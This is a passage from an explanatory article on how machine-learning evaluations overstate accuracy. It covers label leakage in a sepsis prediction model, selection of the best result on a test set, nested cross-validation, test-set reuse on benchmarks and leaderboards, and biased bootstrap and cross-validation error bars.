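Part of the gap between Epic's AUC and Michigan's may come from how each defined sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest that nonclinical labels contributed to the gap, along with the antibiotics feature and differences between hospitals. Cull and colleagues identified sepsis from diagnosis codes in a 2023 validation and found an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a later version of the model on one set of patients and found AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under three standard definitions. But differing definitions can't explain the fall from 0.87 to 0.47, since Kamran and colleagues used one definition throughout.

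An early cut-off also leaves the model with less data. Patients with sepsis had a median of 79 laboratory and medication orders on record when they met the criteria, but only 22 at the first sign of treatment. To separate this effect from reliance on treatment, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about orders. When the cut-off moved from the middle one to the earliest, the simple model's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, and that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

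So about 9 of the 15 points that Epic's model lost may have little to do with orders. The other 6 are a rough estimate of how much it depended on orders, and that estimate could be too low. Nurses may check vital signs more often when someone suspects sepsis, so even the simple model's predictions could partly reflect that suspicion. Whatever caused the drop, only a fifth of patients with sepsis triggered an alert before clinicians had begun to act, when it would be most useful.

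Another objection is that clinicians' suspicion can be a legitimate input. A model can use an antibiotic order as soon as it is in the record. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, therefore isn't quite right to present the antibiotics feature as leakage on the grounds that the model would not have this information in real use. Yang and colleagues distinguish this problem from ordinary leakage because the order is available at the time of the prediction but can't help the model warn clinicians about something they already suspect.

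Clinicians' actions can be very informative. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalizations in which models used only administrative data and the activity of the care team, with no vital signs, laboratory results or notes. These models came close to the published performance of models that used the full record. A hospital predicting how many intensive-care beds it will need tomorrow has good reason to use this information. But the same accuracy is weak evidence that the model can spot a patient whom the staff have overlooked.

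### Later versions of the sepsis model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. When they moved the cut-off earlier, to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. As of August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organizations still used the old one.

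These results have two limits. The test's definition of sepsis requires both a culture and antibiotics, and clinicians could see the new version's alerts. An alert that leads a doctor to order both can therefore help create the case it predicted, although the rate of sepsis did not rise after the hospitals switched versions. The test also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

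Dutta and colleagues avoided the influence of alerts by running the new version silently for 198,494 visits to hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They report no significant loss of performance before treatment, and counting only scores from before blood cultures or antibiotics did make little or no difference. Under the definition that the model was trained on, however, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test. The AUC fell, but a measure that depends on how common sepsis is among the patients tested rose. This suggests that the two AUCs describe different groups of patients, so the fall may not be due to timing alone. The model's inputs still include medications that patients receive, so its better results don't show that it can perform well without clues from treatment.

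In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version without local retraining on 31,951 hospitalizations. They took one score per hospitalization, using the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUC of 0.86. No one could choose scores this way in practice, because it requires knowing who will develop sepsis and when.

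They then tested, at each hour of the stay, whether recent scores could separate patients who would develop sepsis in the next eight hours from those who would not. The AUC averaged 0.62 over the stay. Other teams found a much smaller drop when they assessed each prediction separately. Dutta and colleagues, for example, found 0.84 with the same eight-hour horizon. Local retraining may account for some of the difference. Another possible reason is that Tuttle and colleagues compared patients only with others at the same hour of their stay, so the model gained nothing from the fact that most sepsis begins soon after arrival.

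### Deciding when a feature is legitimate

A common rule is that a model must not use information from the future. Davis, Matheny and colleagues (2023), in *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care*, argue that this "no time machine" rule is too simple for clinical models, and that some label leakage is appropriate. They recommend considering the cadence, perspective and applicability of the predictions. For the cases above, this means asking when and how often the model makes a prediction, what the person who receives it already knows, and which patients and decisions it is meant for. The table gives the answers for several features:

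| Feature | Intended use | Is it legitimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes code from an earlier admission | Predicting death when the patient arrives | Yes, if staff had finalised the code by then |
| Brain death code from the current admission | Predicting death during that admission | No, staff assign it after discharge |
| Blood-pressure drug | Predicting who will develop high blood pressure | No, it usually shows that a doctor has already diagnosed the condition |
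| Antibiotic order | Warning of sepsis before clinicians suspect it | No, the order is a sign that they already do |
| Antibiotic order | Ranking patients already under treatment by their risk of dying | Yes, the order is in the record at that point |

To apply the framework, a developer needs to know when each piece of information became available, and the dates in a record can be misleading. A blood sample taken at 6:00 may not produce a result until 9:00, so a model that runs at 7:00 can't use the result. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time the system stored each entry. They warn against relying on the "present on admission" flag that US hospitals attach to diagnostic codes. Hospitals add this flag only after assigning the codes, although it seems to show what staff knew when the patient arrived.

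## How does reporting the best of many results inflate the score?

Developers usually try several algorithms, settings and random seeds, and naturally keep the model that scores best. If they also report the test score they used to choose it, that score is too high on average, as it was for the better of the two guessing classifiers in the first section. This is called selection on the test set. Each score is the model's true accuracy plus a chance error, and the highest score usually belongs to a model whose score was raised by chance.

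### The expected maximum

Suppose a developer tests 20 models on the same 200 cases, and each model has a true accuracy of 80%. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 0.028. If the scores are independent and roughly normal, the highest of 20 is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the winner shows about

0.80 + 1.87 × 0.028 ≈ 0.85.

The models are equally good, so the extra five points are all inflation. On 200 new cases, the winner would score 80% on average.

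The table gives the expected inflation, in percentage points, for other numbers of models and test cases:

| Models compared | Standard errors above the truth | 200 test cases | 2,000 test cases | 20,000 test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.1 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

The inflation from reporting the best result grows slowly with the number of models and is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test cases. A larger test set therefore reduces this inflation, though it does not reduce inflation from leakage or a mismatched test set.

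Real models also tend to fail on the same difficult cases, so their scores rise and fall together. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the inflation becomes

inflation = (expected maximum in standard errors) × (standard error) × √(1 − ρ).

Chance error that all the models share doesn't affect which one scores highest, and it averages out to zero. When the models' chance errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.75, the inflation for 20 models on 200 cases falls by half, to 2.6 points.

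If some models are better than others, picking the one with the highest score is a sensible way to find a good one. Suppose the true accuracies of the 20 models vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points, the same as the chance error. On average, the winning model then scores about 87.5% and has a true accuracy of about 83.7%. Choosing by score gained the developer 3.7 points of true accuracy, but reporting the winning score overstates the model's true accuracy by about another 3.7 points.

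### Settings, stopping points, seeds and thresholds

The same calculation applies to any choice that a developer makes by looking at test scores, including some that don't feel like comparing models.

Tuning is the most obvious case, since a search over hyperparameters can produce hundreds of scores. Early stopping is another case, because a neural network passes through its training data many times and the developer may keep the version from the pass with the best test score. Versions from neighbouring passes are nearly the same model, so picking the best of 100 of them inflates the score much less than picking the best of 100 independent models would.

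A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. It may determine a network's initial weights or the order of the training data. Picking the best seed doesn't raise the score of a method that produces the same model every time, as logistic regression did in Roth's experiments. But if the seed also determines the train-test split, each seed gives a different test set, and a developer who keeps the best-scoring seed may only have found the easiest test cases.

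Choosing the classification threshold on the test data can also inflate accuracy. If a classifier assigns random scores to 100 ill and 100 healthy people, its expected accuracy is 50% at any threshold fixed in advance. If the developer instead picks the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on these 200 people, the expected accuracy is about 54%. The developer has 201 thresholds to choose from, but neighbouring ones classify nearly everyone alike, so the inflation is only about as large as from picking the best of five independent random classifiers. The AUC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold.

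Researchers who compare algorithms on one dataset may also be tempted to report only the best result. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* (2009) separates the bias caused by tuning an algorithm from the bias caused by choosing among algorithms, and warns that reporting only the best of 124 results gives a considerably over-optimistic estimate. Readers who see only the best algorithm's result can't correct for this, because the correction depends on how many others the researchers tried.

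### How much tuning alone can inflate a score

A separate test set avoids all this, but with small datasets developers often report the winning cross-validation score instead.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the effect using simulated data. Each dataset had 20 people in each of two classes and 6,000 features that were pure noise, so any classifier's true error rate was 50%. For each of two kinds of classifier, they chose the setting with the lowest cross-validated error and tested the resulting classifier on 20,000 new cases. They repeated this for at least 1,000 datasets.

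| Classifier | Mean cross-validated error of the chosen setting | Mean error on new cases | Datasets with an estimated error below 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids | 37.8% | 50.0% | 18.5% |
| Support vector machine | 41.7% | 50.0% | 22.2% |

For the support vector machine, features were selected again in every round, so the bias didn't come from choosing features on the full dataset, the mistake described earlier. In more than a fifth of the datasets, each classifier looked over 20 points better than it was. A researcher with one such dataset could easily have believed that the features predicted something.

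Varma and Simon also explain why some bias is almost inevitable. Suppose K settings all have the same true error, and each independent estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. The chance that the lowest estimate is below the true error is 1 − (1/2)^K, or about 97% for five settings.

Varma and Simon's datasets were extreme, with 150 times as many features as people. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, used 13 ordinary benchmark datasets and a classifier with only two hyperparameters. They compared tuning once on all the data before cross-validation with tuning separately within each round. Tuning once gave a lower error estimate on all 13 datasets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points. These differences are small compared with those Varma and Simon found, but often as large as the differences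 between competing algorithms.

A biased evaluation can change which algorithm appears to win. Under fair tuning, three classifiers performed about equally well across 13 datasets, with average ranks of 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08. Cawley and Talbot then evaluated one of them using a popular shortcut, which is to tune on the first five of each dataset's many train-test splits and use the median settings for every split. That classifier's average rank improved to 1.23, while the other two worsened to 2.38 each, and the difference was statistically significant. Part of the advantage comes from tuning on cases that later appear in test sets. But the shortcut also helped on simulated data with no such reuse, because the median of five tuning runs varies less than the single run a developer would have in practice.

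Too much tuning can also make the model itself worse. In another simulation, Cawley and Talbot tuned a classifier on 1,000 datasets of 64 cases each. The cross-validated error fell with every step of the search, but the average true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, because the search had started to fit chance patterns in the sample. On real data, they replaced the classifier's single scale setting with a separate one for each feature. With all the scales set equal, the new version should be able to match the simpler one, but it had significantly lower test error on only one of the 13 datasets. On a heart disease dataset with 170 training cases, the test error rose from 16.7% to 22.8%.

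### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation removes most of this bias by treating tuning as part of training. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 candidate settings, it works as follows:

1. The developer splits the data into five outer folds and sets one aside.
2. On the other four, the developer runs an ordinary five-fold cross-validation for each of the 20 settings.
3. The developer picks the setting with the best average score and fits a model with it on all four outer folds.
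4. That model classifies the cases in the fold set aside, and the developer records its score.
5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4 with each of the other outer folds set aside in turn, and averages the five scores.
6. To build the model for actual use, the developer runs steps 2 and 3 once more on all the data.

Tuning and fitting a model without an outer loop takes 20 × 5 + 1 = 101 fits. The outer loop, which keeps tuning from inflating the accuracy estimate, adds 5 × 101 = 505 fits, five times as many. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* said that choosing the algorithm in the inner loop as well would take an extreme amount of computation. Cawley and Talbot argued a year later that cheap parallel computing left little excuse for biased shortcuts.

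As with any cross-validation, the result estimates how well a procedure performs, and here the procedure includes the search. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* (2003) notes that once a developer has used all the data to build a specific model, none is left to test that model independently. The five outer rounds may choose five different settings, which doesn't invalidate the average but may suggest that the tuning is unstable.

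In Varma and Simon's simulations, the nested estimate of error for shrunken centroids averaged 54.2% on pure noise, where the true error was 50.0%. For support vector machines on data with ten useful features, it averaged 35.3%, against a true error of 32.0%. Varma and Simon attribute these remaining overestimates to training on 39 people instead of 40. That can't explain the pure-noise result, because a classifier trained on pure noise has a true error of 50% however many people it is trained on. A more likely cause is that they left out one person at a time, which always leaves the other class in the majority in the training data. The next section covers this problem.

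Nested cross-validation is much older than these simulations. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* (2014) traces it to the statistician Mervyn Stone, who called it the "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice". It protects only against inflation from choices made inside the loop. If a developer dislikes the nested score, changes the list of settings and runs everything again, they are selecting on the outer folds.

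### When many people share one test set

Public benchmarks and competitions let thousands of people test models on the same cases, often for years. People look at the scores and decide what to try next. This adaptive reuse can inflate a score much faster than picking the best of many models fixed in advance. The table above describes the problem only when all the models are fixed in advance, in which case a test set of 20,000 cases would be safe enough.

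In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe a simple attack on a competition leaderboard. The participant submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that scored at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each test case. Each kept submission agrees with the true labels slightly more often than chance, and voting combines these small advantages. With 4,000 test cases and 1,000 random submissions, the best single submission should score about 53%, while by a rough calculation the majority vote should score about 61%. On any other test cases, the majority vote would still be expected to score 50%.

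Reusing a test set can inflate a score even when nobody is cheating. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst who follows a reasonable-looking procedure with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 test cases and 10,000 features, all unrelated to the labels. The analyst keeps only features whose correlation with the label has the same sign in both sets and isn't tiny in either, then combines the 500 with the strongest training-set correlations into a classifier. Its accuracy on the test set was over 63%. The standard error with 10,000 test cases is only half a point, so choosing the best of any realistic number of fixed models could not have produced this result. Because the analyst had used the test set to check each feature, the 500 chosen features together carried a lot of information about the test labels.

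Dwork and colleagues' remedy, the reusable holdout, puts a program between the analyst and the test set:

1. The analyst works freely with the training set and submits a model for checking.
2. The program compares the model's training score with its test score.
3. If the two are close, within a threshold such as 0.04 plus some random noise, the program returns only the training score.
4. If they differ by more, the program returns the test score with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

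An analyst who isn't overfitting learns almost nothing about the test set and can keep asking questions. In the simulation, the program stopped the analyst from overfitting, although the reported accuracy could be off by up to 0.04. Under the formula for the mathematical guarantee, however, answering 1,000 questions to within 0.04 with 95% confidence would take more than ten million test cases, even with the smallest budget. Dwork and colleagues used looser parameters in the simulation and say the values in the proof are not meant for direct use.

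Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler because a leaderboard only needs to show each team's best result. When a team submits a model, the organiser's program compares its score with the team's previous best. If the new score is better by a set margin, the program publishes it, rounded. Otherwise it shows the old score again. A team using the voting attack therefore learns which few submissions set a new record, and nothing about the rest. An ordinary leaderboard's worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the Ladder's grows only with a power of the logarithm of that number.

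They also tried the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts such contests. The rankings hardly changed, so the protection did the participants little harm. It also made little difference to accuracy, because the competition had hardly any overfitting. A team can weaken the protection by opening many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test cases sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

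### Has reuse worn out the popular benchmarks?

ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, was the main benchmark for image classifiers in the 2010s, and researchers tested on the same 50,000 images for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They did the same for CIFAR-10 with 2,000 images. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images than on the original test set, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images.

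Later papers sometimes cite these drops as evidence of overfitting to the test set. Roth, for example, presents the ImageNet result as evidence that repeated reuse had inflated the original scores. Recht and colleagues concluded the opposite. They split the drop into three parts:

old score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error.

The adaptivity gap is the inflation from fitting models to the old test images. The distribution gap is the change in accuracy caused by drawing the new images from a slightly different population. The sampling error was at most about one point on ImageNet, far too small to explain the drop in accuracy.

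The models kept almost the same ranking on the new test sets, and the better ones tended to lose slightly less accuracy. Each extra percentage point on the old ImageNet test set corresponded to 1.1 extra points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.7. If the adaptivity gap were the main cause of the drop, newer models should have lost the most, since researchers had developed them after more years of testing on the same images.

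Slightly harder images would produce this pattern. In a simple model that Recht and colleagues propose, each classifier has a skill, each image has a difficulty, and accuracy is Φ(skill − average difficulty) after rescaling, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. We can check this against their results by converting each accuracy back to the normal scale:

| Classifier | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Drop on the normal scale |
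|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet, the best on the old test set | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| Fisher vectors, an older method | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 0.32 |

A nearly constant shift in difficulty accounts for most of the drop in all four. The shift is slightly larger for the best classifiers, which could be due to a point or two of overfitting, but a wider spread of difficulty in the new images would have the same effect.

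Recht and colleagues also showed how easily a test set's difficulty can change. They asked paid workers to pick out the images that belonged to each category, then built three test sets that differed in how often workers had selected the images. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set of images selected least often, 3.2 points lower on the middle set, and 2.1 points higher on the set selected most often. All three sets contained only correctly labelled images from the same source.

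This doesn't fully explain the main result. Workers selected the images in the hardest new set about as often as the original ones (73% and 71% of the time), so by this measure the two sets should have been equally difficult. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison would not detect reuse that inflated every model's score by the same amount. To rule that out, researchers would need new test cases drawn at random from the same population as the old ones.

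Kaggle usually divides a competition's test set at random into a public part, which supplies the leaderboard scores while the competition runs, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the public and private scores in 120 competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Even among the top tenth of submissions, the accuracy gap was typically under one percentage point. Gaps were often larger than chance alone would produce, especially for the top submissions, but with tens of thousands of test cases even a tiny gap can be statistically significant.

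Three exceptions among the competitions scored by accuracy had unusual test sets. One had only 90 public test cases, another had data from seven people, and in the third the split between public and private cases wasn't properly random.

Several things may explain why reuse does so little harm in practice. The test sets are mostly large, and competitors use similar methods, so their models' errors are correlated. Blum and Hardt add that people who only check whether a new model clearly beats their last one are in effect following the Ladder algorithm. These factors offer little protection to a medical researcher with 100 patients and no private test set.

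### Publishing only the best variant

Unlike Kaggle competitors, some AI companies on Chatbot Arena have been able to choose their final score after seeing it. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could privately test several variants of a model, see the scores, and publish only the one they liked. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models.

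If 27 variants were equally good and their scores were independent, the top scorer would, on average, score about two standard errors above its true level. But some variants are probably better than others, so part of the top scorer's lead is real. The number of variants alone therefore doesn't show how much any published score was inflated.

The companies also received unequal amounts of data from the site, which they can use for training. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that even limited extra data could improve results on ArenaHard, a test set of similar questions, by up to 112% in relative terms. Such a gain is real for questions like those on the site, but it may not carry over to other uses. The inflation from choosing among variants is easier to remove, because the site could rank the chosen variant using only votes cast after the choice.

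## Which resampling methods mislead, and how reliable are their error bars?

A researcher with 100 patients usually has no new ones to test a model on, so the same patients have to serve for both training and testing. The two main methods for reusing data this way, which statisticians call resampling, are cross-validation and the bootstrap. Either can give an accuracy estimate that is too high or too low, even when the data contain no duplicates, related records or leaked features, and it is hard to tell how precise the estimate is.

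### The bootstrap's built-in overlap

A bootstrap resample consists of n random draws, with replacement, from a dataset of n cases, so some cases usually appear several times and others not at all. The chance that a given case is never drawn is (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 0.368 unless n is very small, so each resample contains about 63.2% of the cases.

The naive way to estimate error is to train a model on the resample, test it on the original dataset, and average over many resamples. This means that 63.2% of the test cases are also in the training data. With the coin-toss labels from the first section, a nearest-neighbour classifier makes no mistakes on those cases and is wrong about half the time on the rest:

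error = 0.632 × 0 + 0.368 × 0.5 = 0.184.

It reports an error of 18% when the true error is 50%. A larger dataset doesn't help, because the overlap stays at 63.2%.

The out-of-bag bootstrap tests each model only on the cases left out of its resample. This removes the overlap and gives the correct 50% error rate here. When there is something to learn, however, the out-of-bag error is usually too high, because each model is trained on only about 63.2% of the distinct cases, while the final model will be trained on all of them.

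The optimism-corrected bootstrap instead tries to measure the inflation and subtract it:

1. The developer fits a model to the full dataset and measures its error on that same dataset, called the apparent error.
2. The developer fits another model to a resample, and measures its error on the resample and on the original dataset.
3. The second error minus the first is an estimate of the optimism.
4. The developer averages this difference over many resamples and adds it to the apparent error.

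This can work well for a model too rigid to memorise cases, such as a regression with few features. It fails completely for the nearest-neighbour classifier. The apparent error and the error on the resample are both zero, and the error on the original dataset is 18.4%, so the "corrected" error is the same 18.4% as before.

Another approach is to average the out-of-bag error, which tends to be too high, with the apparent error, which is too low. The .632 estimator gives them weights of 0.632 and 0.368. The .632+ estimator, which Efron and Tibshirani proposed in 1997, shifts more weight to the out-of-bag error when the model overfits. Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, give the weight on the out-of-bag error as

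w = 0.632 / (1 − 0.368R), where R = (out-of-bag error − apparent error) / (no-information error − apparent error).

The no-information error is the error the model would have if features and labels were unrelated, calculated by comparing every prediction with every label. In the coin-toss data it is 50%, so R = 1 and w = 1.

| Method | Error reported for the coin-toss data |
|---|---|
| Testing on the training data | 0% |
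| Naive bootstrap | 18.4% |
| Optimism-corrected bootstrap | 18.4% |
| .632 | 31.6% |
| .632+ | 50% |
| Out-of-bag | 50% |

The .632+ estimator can still be too optimistic when the labels are partly predictable. Suppose a nearest-neighbour classifier has a training error of zero, an out-of-bag error of 30% and a no-information error of 50%. Then the relative overfitting rate R is 0.6, the weight w on the out-of-bag error is 0.81, and the estimated error is 24%. That estimate is right only if training on all the cases, instead of about 63.2% of them, would lower the error by six points.

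### When resampling is too pessimistic

Cross-validation also trains on less data than the final model will have. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) simulated logistic regression with 100 cases and 20 features. The model's true error averaged 28.7%. Ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on 90 cases, estimated the error at 30.4%, and a single split with 80 training cases estimated it at 33.3%.

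Leave-one-out cross-validation almost removes this bias, since each model trains on all the cases but one, but it can underestimate accuracy. Suppose a dataset has 17 ill and 17 healthy people, and the classifier ignores the features and predicts whichever class is more common in its training data. Holding out an ill person leaves 16 ill and 17 healthy, so the classifier predicts "healthy". When a healthy person is held out, it predicts "ill". It therefore scores 0%, although it would be right about half the time on new people from a balanced population.

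Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, call this distributional bias. If N cases have an average label of μ, holding out a case with label y leaves a training average of

(μN − y) / (N − 1).

The training average therefore reveals the held-out label exactly, and a model that outputs the negative of that average gets a perfect AUC on any dataset. Ordinary models have the opposite bias. When the features have little predictive value, these models predict something close to the training average, which is always slightly further from the held-out label than the full-dataset average is. Even this tiny shift can lower the AUC, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores and leave-one-out has to pool scores from N different models to calculate it.

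Austin and colleagues tested leave-one-out cross-validation on random data, where the AUC should be 0.5. Logistic regression averaged 0.23. With strong regularisation, a penalty that pulls predictions towards the average, its AUC was 0. Random forests and a five-nearest-neighbours classifier were much less affected, at 0.48 each.

Distributional bias is probably why Varma and Simon's nested estimate of error on pure noise was above 50%. It may also have contributed to the below-chance accuracies in the reanalysis of the suicidal-ideation study, which had exactly 17 people in each group.

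Austin and colleagues propose removing one random case of the opposite class from the training data each time a case is held out. In the example above, every model then trains on 16 ill and 16 healthy people. On random data, this brought the AUC of logistic regression back to about 0.5. On 49 public datasets, each cut to at most 50 cases, the median AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.81. In four reanalyses of published medical data, the gain was only 0.005 to 0.021. Holding out several cases at once also works, but only if every test fold has exactly the same mix of classes.

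Rescaling each prediction relative to the model's predictions on its own training data is a more obvious way to cancel the shift, but it inflates the performance estimate because those training predictions carry information about the held-out label. When Austin and colleagues tried this with a nearest-neighbour classifier on random data, the AUC was always above 0.5, and above 0.8 when one class was much larger than the other.

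Pessimistic bias can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. Distributional bias penalises strongly regularised models most, so tuning by leave-one-out favours more flexible ones. Nested cross-validation doesn't prevent the bias if the outer loop leaves out one case at a time.

### Why the error bars are too narrow

Papers often report a cross-validated score with a margin of error. The usual margin wrongly treats the errors on different cases as independent. Cases in the same fold are classified by the same model, and with five folds, any two models share three-quarters of their training cases. Each case also helps to train the models that classify cases in the other folds.

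For n cases in K folds, the variance of the average error is

variance = (1/n) × [a₁ + (n/K − 1) × a₂ + (n − n/K) × a₃],

where a₁ is the variance of a single error, a₂ is the covariance of two errors in the same fold, and a₃ is the covariance of two errors in different folds. The usual formula keeps only a₁. Small correlations matter because there are so many pairs. With 100 cases and a correlation of just 0.01 between any two errors, the variance is 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99 times the usual estimate.

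It would help if developers could estimate this variance from the cross-validation run itself. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula can do so without bias for every possible distribution of data. The difficulty is easiest to see by writing the variance as

variance = (expected square of the average error) − (expected average error)².

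Squaring the observed average gives an unbiased estimate of the first term. Estimating the second without bias would require multiplying two independent estimates of the average error. One run of cross-validation doesn't provide them, because any two of its errors may be correlated by an unknown amount. The theorem doesn't rule out estimates that are nearly right, or that are right under extra assumptions.

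Repeating cross-validation with new random splits averages out the effect of any one split but adds no new cases. A developer who runs five-fold cross-validation 100 times and divides the standard deviation of the 500 scores by √500 will get a tiny margin of error that is almost useless for judging how the model would do on other patients.

### Which error cross-validation estimates

A hospital wants to know the error of the model it has bought. A researcher comparing algorithms may instead want the average error of the models an algorithm would produce from different training sets of the same size. One might expect cross-validation to estimate the error of the hospital's particular model, since it uses the data that produced that model.

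Bates and colleagues showed that cross-validation is better at estimating the average error of models trained on different samples from the same population than the error of the particular model a developer has fitted. For ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, they proved that once the features are fixed, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error. Cross-validating on new outcomes for the same patients would therefore be just as informative about the original model. This independence also holds for the bootstrap, and for a single split if the developer refits the model on all the data afterwards.

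The proof covers only this kind of model. In simulations of logistic regression, the cross-validated error tracked the error of the particular model, but only weakly. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues note that the difference between the two errors is often negligible in practice, though it can be substantial for flexible methods such as random forests with many features. A hospital that needs the error of one particular model can avoid the problem by testing that model, without refitting it, on cases not used to build it.

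### How often the intervals contain the right answer

Bates and colleagues simulated a difficult case with 90 people and 1,000 features, only four of which mattered. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The true variance was 2.65 times the usual estimate, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

They propose a correction that they also call nested cross-validation, although it doesn't involve tuning. The developer sets one fold aside, cross-validates on the others, and compares the resulting error estimate with the error on the fold set aside. The squared difference reflects both the error of the cross-validated estimate and the chance error in a small fold. The developer subtracts an estimate of the chance error and averages the result over many random splits. In the same simulation, this correction cut the miss rate to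 about 13%, but it requires hundreds or thousands of model fits.

Roth tested 95% intervals for the AUC on 1,833 real datasets. For each dataset, Roth ran five-fold cross-validation on half the rows and checked whether the resulting interval contained the AUC on the other half. The usual interval is the average of the five scores plus or minus 1.96 × SD/√5, where SD is the standard deviation of the scores. It contained the held-out AUC only 55% of the time. A multiplier of 2.78 is more appropriate for only five scores, and using it raised the figure to 70%.

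The training data that folds share, which Roth blames for the shortfall, can explain only part of it, because the AUC on the held-out rows is also an estimate. If it is about as noisy as the cross-validated one, an interval of exactly the right width would contain it only 83% of the time. By the same rough calculation, five independent scores would give 76% with the usual interval and 88% with the larger multiplier. So dependence between folds and any bias from smaller training sets together account for roughly 20 of the 40 missing points. Noise in the held-out rows may also explain why coverage was about the same for small and large datasets, since both that noise and the width of the interval shrink as datasets grow.

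The most successful of six methods in a second round of tests omitted the division by √5, and its intervals contained the held-out value about 87% of the time. Roth recommends this method, but the width of its intervals is somewhat arbitrary. Switching from five folds to ten would make them about 40% wider on the same dataset, because scores from smaller folds vary more.

A bootstrap method did worst, at 22% for decision trees. Overlap seems a likelier cause than the instability of trees, which Roth blames. The method runs five-fold cross-validation on each bootstrap resample, which contains repeated cases. If the folds are random, a test case has about a 55% chance (1 − e^(−0.8)) of having a copy in the training folds. Trees memorise such copies, which would push the whole interval too high. The method did better, at 67%, for logistic regression, which memorises much less. Schulz-Kümpel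 and colleagues describe a version of the bootstrap that avoids this overlap by holding out all copies of a case together.

These problems affect the error bars more than the error estimate. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues report a consensus in earlier comparisons that ten-fold cross-validation, preferably repeated, generally gives reliable estimates of error.

### Small test sets and selective publication

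Accuracy estimates from a separate test set can also have a wide margin of error. The civil-war model from the first section, tested on only 11 outbreaks of war, had an AUC of 0.85 with a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.95. The AUC is the average, across the 11 outbreaks, of the share of peaceful cases that the model scored lower than that outbreak. Moving a single outbreak from the top of the ranking to the bottom would therefore lower the AUC by about 0.09. Under a standard approximation, the shares have a standard deviation of about 0.24, which gives the AUC a standard error of 0.24/√11, or about 0.07. Adding thousands of peaceful cases to the test set would hardly reduce this error.

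The original paper reported that the model outperformed four baseline models. Kapoor and Narayanan found that none of the four differences was statistically significant, with one-sided p-values between 0.14 and 0.34. Of the 12 civil-war papers they examined in detail, nine gave no significance test or measure of uncertainty when comparing models.

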